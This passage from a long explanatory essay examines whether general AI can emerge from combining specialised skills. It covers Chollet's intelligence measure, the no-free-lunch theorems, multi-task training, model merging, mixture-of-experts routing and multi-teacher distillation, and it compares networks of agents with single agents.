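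Some skills are easy to combine. If every program reads and writes ordinary text, one program's output can be another's input. That is enough to translate a contract and then check it, but not for work whose parts have to be adjusted to each other, such as the music and pictures in an animated advertisement.

In a system that combines separate skills, the part that chooses among them, passes on the right information and notices failures would provide the generality. Kilov compares the skills to islands in an archipelago. He describes the islands in detail but leaves the bridges between them "tenuous", although a job that needs several skills would depend on the bridges as much as on the islands. The bridges would not have to be perfect, since people also overlook useful combinations of what they know.

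### Having a skill and learning one

Even a system that combines its skills well will encounter jobs that need a skill it doesn't have. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for the range of tasks, the knowledge the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from earlier ones.

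Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. A test of skill would give them the same score. By Chollet's measure, the program that needed only 20 games is far more intelligent, unless its programmers had built the right strategy into it.

Chollet says that developers can give a program skill through built-in knowledge or training data. His extreme example is a program that stores situations with responses to them, then handles each new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game but would be no better at learning the next one. OpenAI Five is a less extreme case. It beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When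 OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

The same achievement can be good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that also work for other things, whereas Deep Blue's chess skill came from its programmers. Chollet concludes that general abilities can produce skill at chess, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

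He wrote that in 2019, when the most publicised systems learned one game at a time. The paper also introduced ARC, the first in the series of puzzle tests to which ARC-AGI-3 belongs. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence of the ability Chollet wanted to measure. His definition also takes into account everything the model learned in training before it saw the games, so the results aren't a complete measurement. They also don't support the archipelago, because Astra is a single model.

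### Monkeys, trees and the moon

People often describe a success at one task as a first step towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same assumption in descriptions of Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3.

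A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, though, and Mitchell's own examples turned out very differently. Deep Blue's methods were of little use beyond similar board games, while GPT-3, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence", was an early member of the series of general-purpose models that now includes Astra. A program has to learn a lot else to predict the next word well, because text covers nearly every subject, even though the task may sound as narrow as playing chess.

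A system's skill at its own task is a poor guide to whether it is a step towards general intelligence. A better test is whether the same method works on tasks it wasn't designed for. A program that writes better match reports because its makers added more templates fails that test.

Mitchell notes that Dreyfus, like many others, thought the unexpected obstacle to progress in AI had always been common sense, such as a driver's knowledge of what traffic cones are for. If he was right, AI systems could master more and more tasks for years without getting much closer to general ability, because all the remaining tasks require the common sense they lack.

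### Is anyone generally intelligent?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected the question on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

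Chollet gives an example of such a blind spot. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow, although the problem looks almost the same.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this because they are approximately Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer that can carry out any computation. He also pointed out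 that people invented chess and 747s with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they haven't confused the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't consider obvious, people have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

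Neither of these abstract arguments is very helpful. Hassabis's theoretical standard is too easy to meet, because with unlimited time, memory and data, even Chollet's program that copies stored responses could master any video game. The standard of solving all possible problems is too hard, and nearly all of those problems are ones nobody would want to solve.

The invention of chess is a better argument because it concerns what people with limited brains have actually done. They have learned a huge number of things that evolution didn't specifically prepare them for, without needing an engineer to add a module for each one. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) takes a sensible middle position. It accepts that completely general intelligence is probably impossible with realistic resources, but still rates humans as more general than other animals or the AI programs of the time.

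Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system with it could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills, which they acknowledge is close to Chollet's measure. They mainly object to his word "general" and his use of people as the standard. Although they reject the question about general intelligence, they would largely agree that a fixed collection of skills isn't enough.

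They still expect specialized systems to do best at individual tasks. In their example, different AIs should fold proteins and laundry. Learning several tasks together can help a model if the tasks share some structure, but it can also make the model worse at each of them, which researchers call negative transfer.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem does and doesn't rule out

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. One of them is about learning. An algorithm sees some examples, *d*, of an unknown rule and has to predict the rule's output for other inputs. Let Φ be its expected error on inputs that were not among the examples. If every possible rule is equally likely, then under common ways of scoring errors, any two algorithms *A* and *B* have the same average:

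E(Φ | *d*, *A*) = E(Φ | *d*, *B*)

For yes-or-no questions, this means that every algorithm averages 50% on unseen cases. For example, suppose a lamp has been on for three nights, and two people predict the next two. One says it will stay on, and the other says it will be off.

| What the lamp does | Correct predictions by "on" | Correct predictions by "off" |
|---|---|---|
| On, on | 2 | 0 |
| On, off | 1 | 1 |
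| Off, on | 1 | 1 |
| Off, off | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, the first three nights don't help. But someone who leaves a porch light on for three nights will probably leave it on again, so in real life "on" is the better prediction.

A similar theorem covers algorithms that search for the best of many options. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all such algorithms do equally well on average over a finite set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and the set must be "closed under permutation", meaning that it includes every reshuffling of the outcomes in each problem. If one problem is to find the highest point in a landscape, the set must also include every landscape made by rearranging the same heights. Real hills have slopes, so walking uphill is a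 sensible way to search them. Igel and Toussaint think sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

The average over all possible problems is uninformative because nearly all of them have no pattern to learn. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. A rule that assigns yes or no to each combination is a list of 1,024 yeses and noes, and 2^1024 such lists are possible. At most about one in a million can be written as a program at least 21 bits shorter than the list. For almost all the others, knowing half of the list would not help predict the rest.

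In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) stresses that he never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely in the real world. If they were, a scientist who always chose the theory that did worst on new data would do as well as one who chose the best. But he warns his critics that to justify an algorithm, they have to show that it suits the patterns in the real world, not just that those patterns exist.

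In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence that neural networks have a general preference for simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data, such as advertising clicks and airline delays, as images and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The networks learned to predict new cases even though the data was not visual. Language models also favoured simple sequences of numbers over complicated ones, even before any training. This preference seems to be useful in many fields, which would help explain why one type of network has replaced many specialised methods.

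The theorems therefore rule out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but they allow a single learner that is good at composing, forecasting and driving. Whether such a learner would beat three specialists depends on how much the tasks have in common, and researchers can find out only by experiment.

### The 1,001st skill

A fair test of the archipelago would use a collection of separately trained programs with no general-purpose model directing them. Researchers would stop developing the collection before anyone wrote the test jobs. If it did those jobs as well as people, Kilov would be right for an employer's purposes, but if it did well only on jobs its builders had foreseen, the critics would be right.

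Researchers could test whether skills build on each other by measuring how many examples it takes to learn each new one. Suppose the first skill takes 10,000 examples. If the 1,001st also takes 10,000, the earlier skills did not help. But if each skill takes just 0.5% fewer examples than the one before, the 1,001st takes only about 67. That would be evidence that narrow skills can add up to the ability that both Chollet and Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure.

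To show that a model has the compact ideas that Krakauer and colleagues describe, researchers would have to examine its internal workings. For example, they might find that it uses one internal representation for gravity, light and sound, and that disabling this representation worsens its answers about all three. If each subject depended on separate mechanisms, the model would be closer to a collection of calculators.

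According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Hassabis regards higher scores on fixed tests as the optimisation of narrow tasks, not as general intelligence. He has proposed a much harder "Einstein test", which would give an AI only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 to see whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Passing would be strong evidence against the idea that AI is only a collection of calculators, provided that the training data contained no later physics. Failing would show much less, because nearly every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed too.

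## Experiments in combining specialised abilities in one model

Engineers have four main ways of giving one model several abilities. They can train it on many tasks together, add up the weights (internal numbers) of separately trained models, add a router that chooses among small sub-networks, or train one model to imitate several specialist models. All four methods produce a single model rather than a network of separate agents that exchange messages.

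### One network for 604 tasks

In joint training, a network learns many tasks at once, and examples from every task adjust the same weights. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt, DeepMind's Gato, which could play Atari video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato's designers first converted the data for every task into tokens, a common format made of small units with a numerical code. A token could stand for a piece of a word, a square of 16 by 16 pixels, a button press in a game or the movement of a robot's joint. The network then learned to predict the next token of text or action, much as a language model does. For the games and robots, it learned by imitating recordings of specialist programs.

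Gato reached at least 50% on more than 450 of its 604 control tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

Reed and colleagues also tested whether earlier training helped the model learn new tasks. They kept four tasks out of the training data, then gave a smaller version of the model a limited number of demonstrations of each. On two of the tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job, the model trained on all the remaining data learned best. Training on text and pictures alone didn't help with the pole, and it made the assembly job harder to learn. It did help with collecting apples in a 3D maze, perhaps because the maze looked a little like a photograph. In Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training did best.

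The most impressive transfer was on the robot arm. All of Gato's robot recordings showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took less than three hours to collect, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's extra training also included some simulated demonstrations, which may have widened the gap. The result is still what one would expect if earlier skills make new ones easier to learn, although this new skill was very close to an old one.

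### When subjects help each other

More recent experiments use language models and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject, and then tested each copy on four subjects. One of these was logic, with problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained.

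| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved the model's maths almost as much as training on maths did. The model's original training text probably included a lot of mathematics, and training on any kind of reasoning may have taught it to use what it already knew rather than giving it new mathematical ability. Yang and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They suspect that logic and puzzles were rarer in the original text, so the model needed direct training on them.

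The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but only 25.4% after further training on maths. A model trained on maths first and then science scored 40.8%. Training on a second subject changes weights that the first may depend on, and the new examples include nothing that would keep those weights in place.

Mixing the subjects in training avoided most of this damage. A model trained on all three at once scored 80.4% in maths, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, while three separate specialists scored 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1%. The mixed model was about as good as the specialists. Its apparent lead in logic is doubtful, because the logic specialist scored 97.7% in another of the paper's measurements.

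Other experiments have found more interference. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a model trained on four subjects together did clearly worse than copies trained separately on each subject in maths, chat and following instructions, and slightly worse in code. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes training a model on chat and maths one after the other. The model got worse at whichever it learned first. It also gained less from the second than it would have without the first, particularly when maths came first.

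### Adding and subtracting weights

Model merging starts with finished specialists and needs little or no further training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as a specialist's weights minus the weights it started from, so it records everything that the specialised training changed:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights, which all the specialists share, and θᵢ is the list for specialist *i*. In the notation of *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), slightly simplified, the merged model is the starting weights plus a scaled sum of the task vectors:

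θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Engineers choose the scaling numbers, λ. Real models have billions of weights, but this example uses only two. Both start at 5, and each λ is 1.

| Pair of specialists | Their weights | Their task vectors | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry and arithmetic | (7, 5) and (5, 4) | (2, 0) and (0, −1) | (7, 4) |
| Formal letters and casual chat | (7, 5) and (3, 5) | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | (5, 5) |

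The poetry and arithmetic specialists changed different weights, so the merged model keeps both changes in full. The other two specialists changed the same weight in opposite directions, so merging them restores the starting model, which has neither skill. Changing the scaling doesn't solve this, because whatever helps one skill hurts the other. Most real pairs of specialists presumably fall between these two cases.

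The simplest method is to average the specialists, which sets each λ to one divided by the number of specialists. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this with specialists in maths, following instructions and software engineering, all trained from the same version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On average, the merged model kept 33% of each specialist's improvement over the starting model. Averaging three specialists shrinks each one's weight changes to a third, so this is almost exactly what one would expect if skill grew in proportion to the change in the weights. The match may be partly luck, because the figure for individual subjects ranged from 25% to 40%.

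Task vectors with different scaling did much better and kept 86% of the improvement. The merged model kept all of the improvement in following instructions but only 73% of the improvement in maths. Ma and colleagues consider merging unreliable because the result depends so much on the scaling and the test.

A driverless car's network can't be merged with a song generator by adding their weights. The method pairs each weight in one network with a counterpart in the other, so both networks need the same number of weights in the same arrangement. A network that turns camera and lidar readings into a path has a different structure from one that turns a written description into sound. A weight that helps to detect kerbs in the first has no counterpart in the second, so adding the two sets of weights would produce meaningless numbers.

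Even two networks with the same design may not merge well if they started from different random weights. Suppose that in one song generator, unit 1 responds to vowels and unit 2 to drumbeats, while in another the roles are swapped. Both generators may work perfectly, but averaging their weights produces two units that cannot distinguish vowels from drumbeats. Merging therefore works best between models trained from the same starting model. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports merging five specialist models, for jobs such as reading text in images and operating screens, which was possible because all five came from one base model.

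### Experts that know no subject

Many large language models contain a "mixture of experts". The name is misleading, because these experts are not separate specialists in fields such as law, medicine or poetry.

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. A router scores each expert for the current token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. The layer adds their outputs in proportion to the scores. If the router chooses two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's.

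The main purpose of a mixture-of-experts design is to save computation. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one expert that processes every token and 384 others, from which the router chooses six for each token.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model usually don't specialise in human subjects, because nobody assigns them any. They and the router learn together from the same mixed text, and they divide the work in whatever way makes the next token easier to predict. The router chooses experts again for every token in every layer. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a Xiaomi model with 256 experts in each of 47 layers, or 12,032 in total. Each token passes through 376 of them, and no single expert could answer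 a question alone.

Developers also discourage the specialisation by subject that the word "expert" implies. DeepSeek's training penalises a model for using its experts very unevenly within a single text, so a router that sent every word of a contract to one "law expert" would be penalised.

Some experts in a mixture-of-experts model may still lean towards particular subjects. *DBES* (2026), a set of measurements of this tendency, found that models differ in how they divide subjects among their experts, and that one of DeepSeek's models was very balanced across all the subjects tested. These findings are only limited evidence about mixture-of-experts models in general.

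Engineers can create real specialists by training the experts separately. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each expert trains independently on its own dataset, in a way that prepares it to work with the others. A router then combines the experts, taking account of their subjects, and engineers can tune the router further. In principle, a hospital could train one expert on its records and a publisher could train another on its novels, without either seeing the other's data.

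Of the designs in this section, this is the closest to the archipelago of experts that Kilov proposed, with the router linking them. But each expert replaces one component in the layers of a shared model and relies on the rest of that model, so a finished chess program or song generator couldn't be plugged in.

### One student, several teachers

Distillation trains one model to copy what specialist models do, instead of combining their weights. Several laboratories that publish their models' weights now use distillation to build their main models.

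*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a simple way to combine specialised abilities in one model. DeepSeek trained specialist models in six areas, including maths, programming and searching the web, as well as models for writing and general questions. The final model then learned from examples the specialists produced. DeepSeek says that models trained this way were "only marginally below" the specialists and that later reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap, but gives no figures.

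A student that learns only from a specialist's finished answers has a weakness. If it makes a slip in the third line of a proof, it is in a position that the teacher's correct proofs never reached, so it hasn't learned how to recover. In the newer method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teachers mark them:

1. Engineers train a general model, make copies of it and train each copy in one subject. These copies are the teachers.
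2. The student, which is another copy, receives a problem and writes an answer.
3. The teacher for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the answer.
4. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
5. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the student gives the word "therefore" a probability of 50%. If the teacher gives it 90%, the score is ln(0.9/0.5), or about +0.6. If the teacher gives it 5%, the score is about −2.3, a strong sign that the student should have written something else. A 1,000-token answer gets 1,000 scores this way, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives the whole answer a single score.

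Ma and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives, always starting from the same model. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement the combined model kept.

| Method | Maths | Following instructions | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Training on one subject after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Copying the teachers' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
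| Adding scaled task vectors | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Joint training | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Distillation did best and had the most even results across subjects, but its lead over joint training is less secure than it looks in the table. In the underlying test scores, the lead was 0.2 percentage points in maths, 1.1 in following instructions and 1.6 in software engineering, where it amounts to only eight tasks out of 500. Xiaomi also developed the method it was testing.

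The paper reports that distillation needed about 25,000 to 30,000 examples each for instruction following and software engineering, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for joint training. But the distillation figures leave out the 150,000 or more examples already used to train each specialist. The bigger advantage may be organisational, because separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, and if one training run fails, the others can continue.

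That would help explain why the method has spread quickly. DeepSeek used joint reinforcement learning for V3.2, but for V4 it replaced this stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teacher models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes two rounds of distillation for a model from the American chipmaker NVIDIA.

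### How close the student comes

Xiaomi has published the most detailed comparison of a large model with its teachers. The table shows MiMo-V2-Flash's scores on the eight tests for which it had a separate specialist teacher. The scores come from the model's technical report, except those for instruction following, which Ma and colleagues added later.

| Test | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
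|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Maths (HMMT 2025) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tool use (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tool use in telecoms (Tau2-Bench) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

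The student matched or slightly beat its teacher on five tests and came close on two more, but in web search it gained less than a third of the teacher's advantage. Its score in creative writing, for which it had no specialist teacher, fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The technical report's claim that the method lets a student "perfectly master teacher expertise" is therefore too strong. The later paper covers only teachers trained by reinforcement learning, so it leaves out the web-search result.

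The web-search teacher was the only one in the table that had not been trained by reinforcement learning, so its outputs may have been less like the student's. Another of Ma's experiments suggests that such a difference matters. The team replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at maths. The student's average maths score had risen from 50.0% to 58.4% with the original teacher, but it fell to 48.6% with the stronger one, and to below 1% in another version of the method. The new teacher assigned low probabilities to many of the student's tokens, so most of its feedback was negative.

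On-policy distillation, like merging, therefore seems to work best between closely related models. Learning from recordings is less restrictive, because the student needs only examples of what the teachers did. Gato, for instance, imitated programs with designs quite different from its own. One could similarly record the outputs of a driving system and a song generator and train a third network on both, though there is little reason to expect either skill to improve the other.

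When a student has several teachers, feedback from one can also have too much influence on the training. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), a student with several teachers did no better than one taught only by the best specialist. The feedback on following instructions varied several times more than the feedback on maths, so it dominated the training. Scaling it down produced most of the improvement the paper reports. *Nash-MOPD* (2026) reports that a small student closed 67% of the gap with its maths teacher when the balance between teachers was fixed, and 98% when the balance was adjusted during training.

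Learning from new teachers can also erode skills the student already has. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes a remedy, borrowed from NVIDIA, in which a frozen copy of the student acts as an extra teacher. The student starts as a merger of the specialists, so the method combines merging and distillation.

The approach has also been used for images. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) used four specialist image generators, each tuned for a different quality such as legible lettering, to train a single student model. The student beat the original generator on all six measures, although it made each picture in four steps instead of 28. It was better at lettering than the lettering specialist, but several other specialists remained the best at what they had been tuned for.

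### The general model came first

The specialists in most of these experiments were general-purpose models with extra training in one area, unlike narrow AI such as Deep Blue. Xiaomi, for example, trained MiMo-V2-Flash's teachers from a model that had already learned from 27 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. A maths teacher made this way can presumably still write a letter. The experiments show that engineers can improve a general model in several ways separately and then keep most of the improvements in one model. They are much weaker evidence that general ability can come from joining narrow systems.

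These experiments also mostly test whether the student can still do what each teacher did, not whether it can combine the teachers' skills or learn new ones faster. Xiaomi did find that training MiMo-V2-Flash on coding tasks improved its maths and general reasoning, which is some evidence of transfer. Ma and colleagues trained new maths and instruction specialists from a combined student and distilled them again. The student then kept 99% of the original improvement, up from 94%, but the extra training alone could explain that gain.

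Most of the generality of today's leading models therefore seems to come from broad training rather than from combining specialists. Reed and colleagues observed in 2022 that general methods that use computing power better had tended to overtake specialised ones eventually. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one example, a general-purpose text-and-image model that was trained further to control robots, navigate buildings, play games and operate screens. When a simulated robot had to pick up objects in places it had never seen, the model succeeded 83% of the time. It beat a specialised program that had learned with access to exact information from the simulator, which should have been an advantage.

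Gato did worse at Atari games than a network of the same design and size that Reed and colleagues trained only on 51 of those games. Gato beat the average human at 23 games, and the Atari-only network did so at 44. In the other seven, the specialist programs that the Atari-only network imitated had also been worse than the average human.

Gato had to share one set of weights among games, robot control, image captions and conversation. Its designers kept it small so that it could control a robot arm in real time, and they thought a larger version would do better. Dedicated systems may therefore have the greatest advantage when a model has to be small and fast. A driverless car also has to react within a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, which may be one reason most self-driving still relies on dedicated systems.

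## Networks of specialised systems

Engineers can't merge a driving model with a song generator, but they could write a third program that sends work to both. Systems in a network like this keep their own weights and designs, and exchange only messages, files and perhaps payments. Almost any system can join, including narrow programs that have nothing in common. Some researchers expect general intelligence to appear first in such a network, as an ability of the whole that no single member has.

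### Services, markets and patchwork

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed one version of the idea in a 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each limited to a particular task, than from a single all-purpose agent. For example, one service might translate contracts and another design circuit boards.

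Drexler's collection of services was "comprehensive" partly because it would include a service for developing new ones. This answers the objection that nobody can write a program in advance for every future job. But a service that could work out what an unfamiliar job requires and build something to do it would already have much of the learning ability that Chollet calls intelligence.

Ben Goertzel, who wrote *Generative AI vs. AGI*, tried to create a market for such services. In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers offer AI programs and charge for them in cryptocurrency. Programs can also pay each other for services. One that answers questions about medical papers might pay another to translate a paper from Japanese, even if their developers have never met. A marketplace like this can work well even if the programs together can't do anything new.

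Tomašev's team at Google DeepMind gave the idea its current name, patchwork AGI, meaning general ability that belongs to a network of agents although no single agent in it has that ability. They think it could arise without anyone planning it, roughly as follows:

1. Developers build many agents with different strengths. The differences come from training, from the tools each agent can use and from its "scaffolding", the surrounding software that guides a model through a particular kind of work.
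2. The agents adopt shared protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect a model to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents describe their abilities and pass tasks to each other.
3. Delegation becomes cheap, so businesses send routine work to inexpensive specialists instead of a leading general-purpose model.
4. An orchestrator, or a market, gives each piece of work to the agent that does it best or most cheaply.
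5. The network covers more and more kinds of work, until its range is as wide as a person's.

The third step depends on the cost of handing work over. Suppose a job has ten parts, and each part costs $1 with a leading model or 10 cents with a specialist. If it costs another $1.50 per part to find a specialist, explain the task and check the result, the specialists cost $16 in total and the single model costs $10. If good protocols cut that overhead to 5 cents per part, the specialists' total falls to $1.50. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while such costs are high, and to grow quickly if they fall to almost nothing. They think a better orchestrator could turn an ordinary network into a patchwork AGI quite suddenly, and that people might not notice at first.

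### Four agents write a financial report

In the main example, a financial report, four agents together analyse a company's finances, which none of them can do alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary.

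The example is less impressive than it sounds, because each agent is mostly just missing a tool. A modern language model in Agent A's place could probably write the whole report if its owner gave it a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes experiments in which one agent with a library of skills performed about as well as a group of agents, while using much less text and time. The single agent did worse once the library contained many skills that were easy to confuse, though sorting them into a hierarchy helped. A network has a clearer advantage when its members have something they can't share, such as private data or a specially trained model.

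Tomašev and colleagues also propose that a patchwork AGI has arrived when a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough different areas of thought to count as general. To watch for this, they would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters form within the network.

A fair test of whether a group of agents can do what one agent cannot do alone would give the single agent the same tools and total budget as the group. An agent that fails after an hour might succeed if given ten hours or a calculator.

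### Groups against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues made almost exactly that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, giving a group the same tools and the same maximum amount of computation as a single agent. In one kind of group, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In another, they discussed the task over several rounds. A third had an orchestrator, and a fourth, the hybrid, had both an orchestrator and direct discussion. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

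| Work | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (orchestrator) | 55 (independent) |
| Finding information online | 31.8 | 34.7 (discussion) | 21 (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (discussion) | 56 (independent) |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (orchestrator) |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
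| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

Across all the tests, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied enormously. Financial analysis divides naturally into parts. One agent can read about regulation while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator needs only their conclusions.

*Minecraft* tasks were the opposite. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. In a group with an orchestrator, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and messages between the agents used up computation they needed for planning.

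The software and typed-command results are less certain. Each model attempted only 20 tasks with each kind of group, so chance could easily explain a difference of two or three percentage points.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could already complete about 45% of the tasks. They tested models no more advanced than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's models would pass that level on many more tasks. Groups of agents could still be useful, because people will also give stronger models harder tasks, on which a single agent usually fails.

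The financial result is the best experimental support for the four-agent example, but it isn't evidence that complementary specialists are needed. Each group ran on a single model, so the improvement came from dividing the work rather than from combining different abilities.

The members also have to be fairly capable. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups built on small language models, with seven or eight billion parameters, got steadily worse as they added members. Groups built on much larger models improved at first, but their scores on reasoning tasks then fell sharply as more members were added.

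### What makes an agent a specialist?

*Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform meant to hold millions of specialised agents. Its developers explicitly hope to reach AGI through such a network. To create each agent, software combines a role, a qualifier and a task, such as a "Senior Analyst" who is "Privacy-focused" and produces charts for financial reports. A language model turns this into a detailed character description, and the platform adds tools from a collection of more than 8,000 tool servers. The agents advertise their abilities on standard "agent cards", and a market-driven orchestrator assigns the work.

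But every agent on Holos starts from the same template, with a language model for reasoning and a general set of tools. The senior analyst is therefore a general-purpose model that has been given a job description. Nie and colleagues justify the design partly with the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem doesn't rule out a single learner that is good at all the jobs people care about.

Giving a model a professional title may add nothing by itself. In one experiment in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), an OpenAI model did no better at data analysis when its prompt gave it a professional title than when it had no role. Specialisation helped only when it gave the model a procedure to follow. The experiment used one old, small model, but the result makes sense because a title contains hardly any information about how to do the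 work.

Even a group that contains an expert may not use that expert well. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise. For example, if an expert estimates that a repair will cost $1,000 and three others guess $3,000, averaging the estimates gives $2,500. Larger teams did worse. However, compromise protected the teams against members who deliberately gave bad information. An agent that always deferred to a self-declared expert could be misled by such a member.

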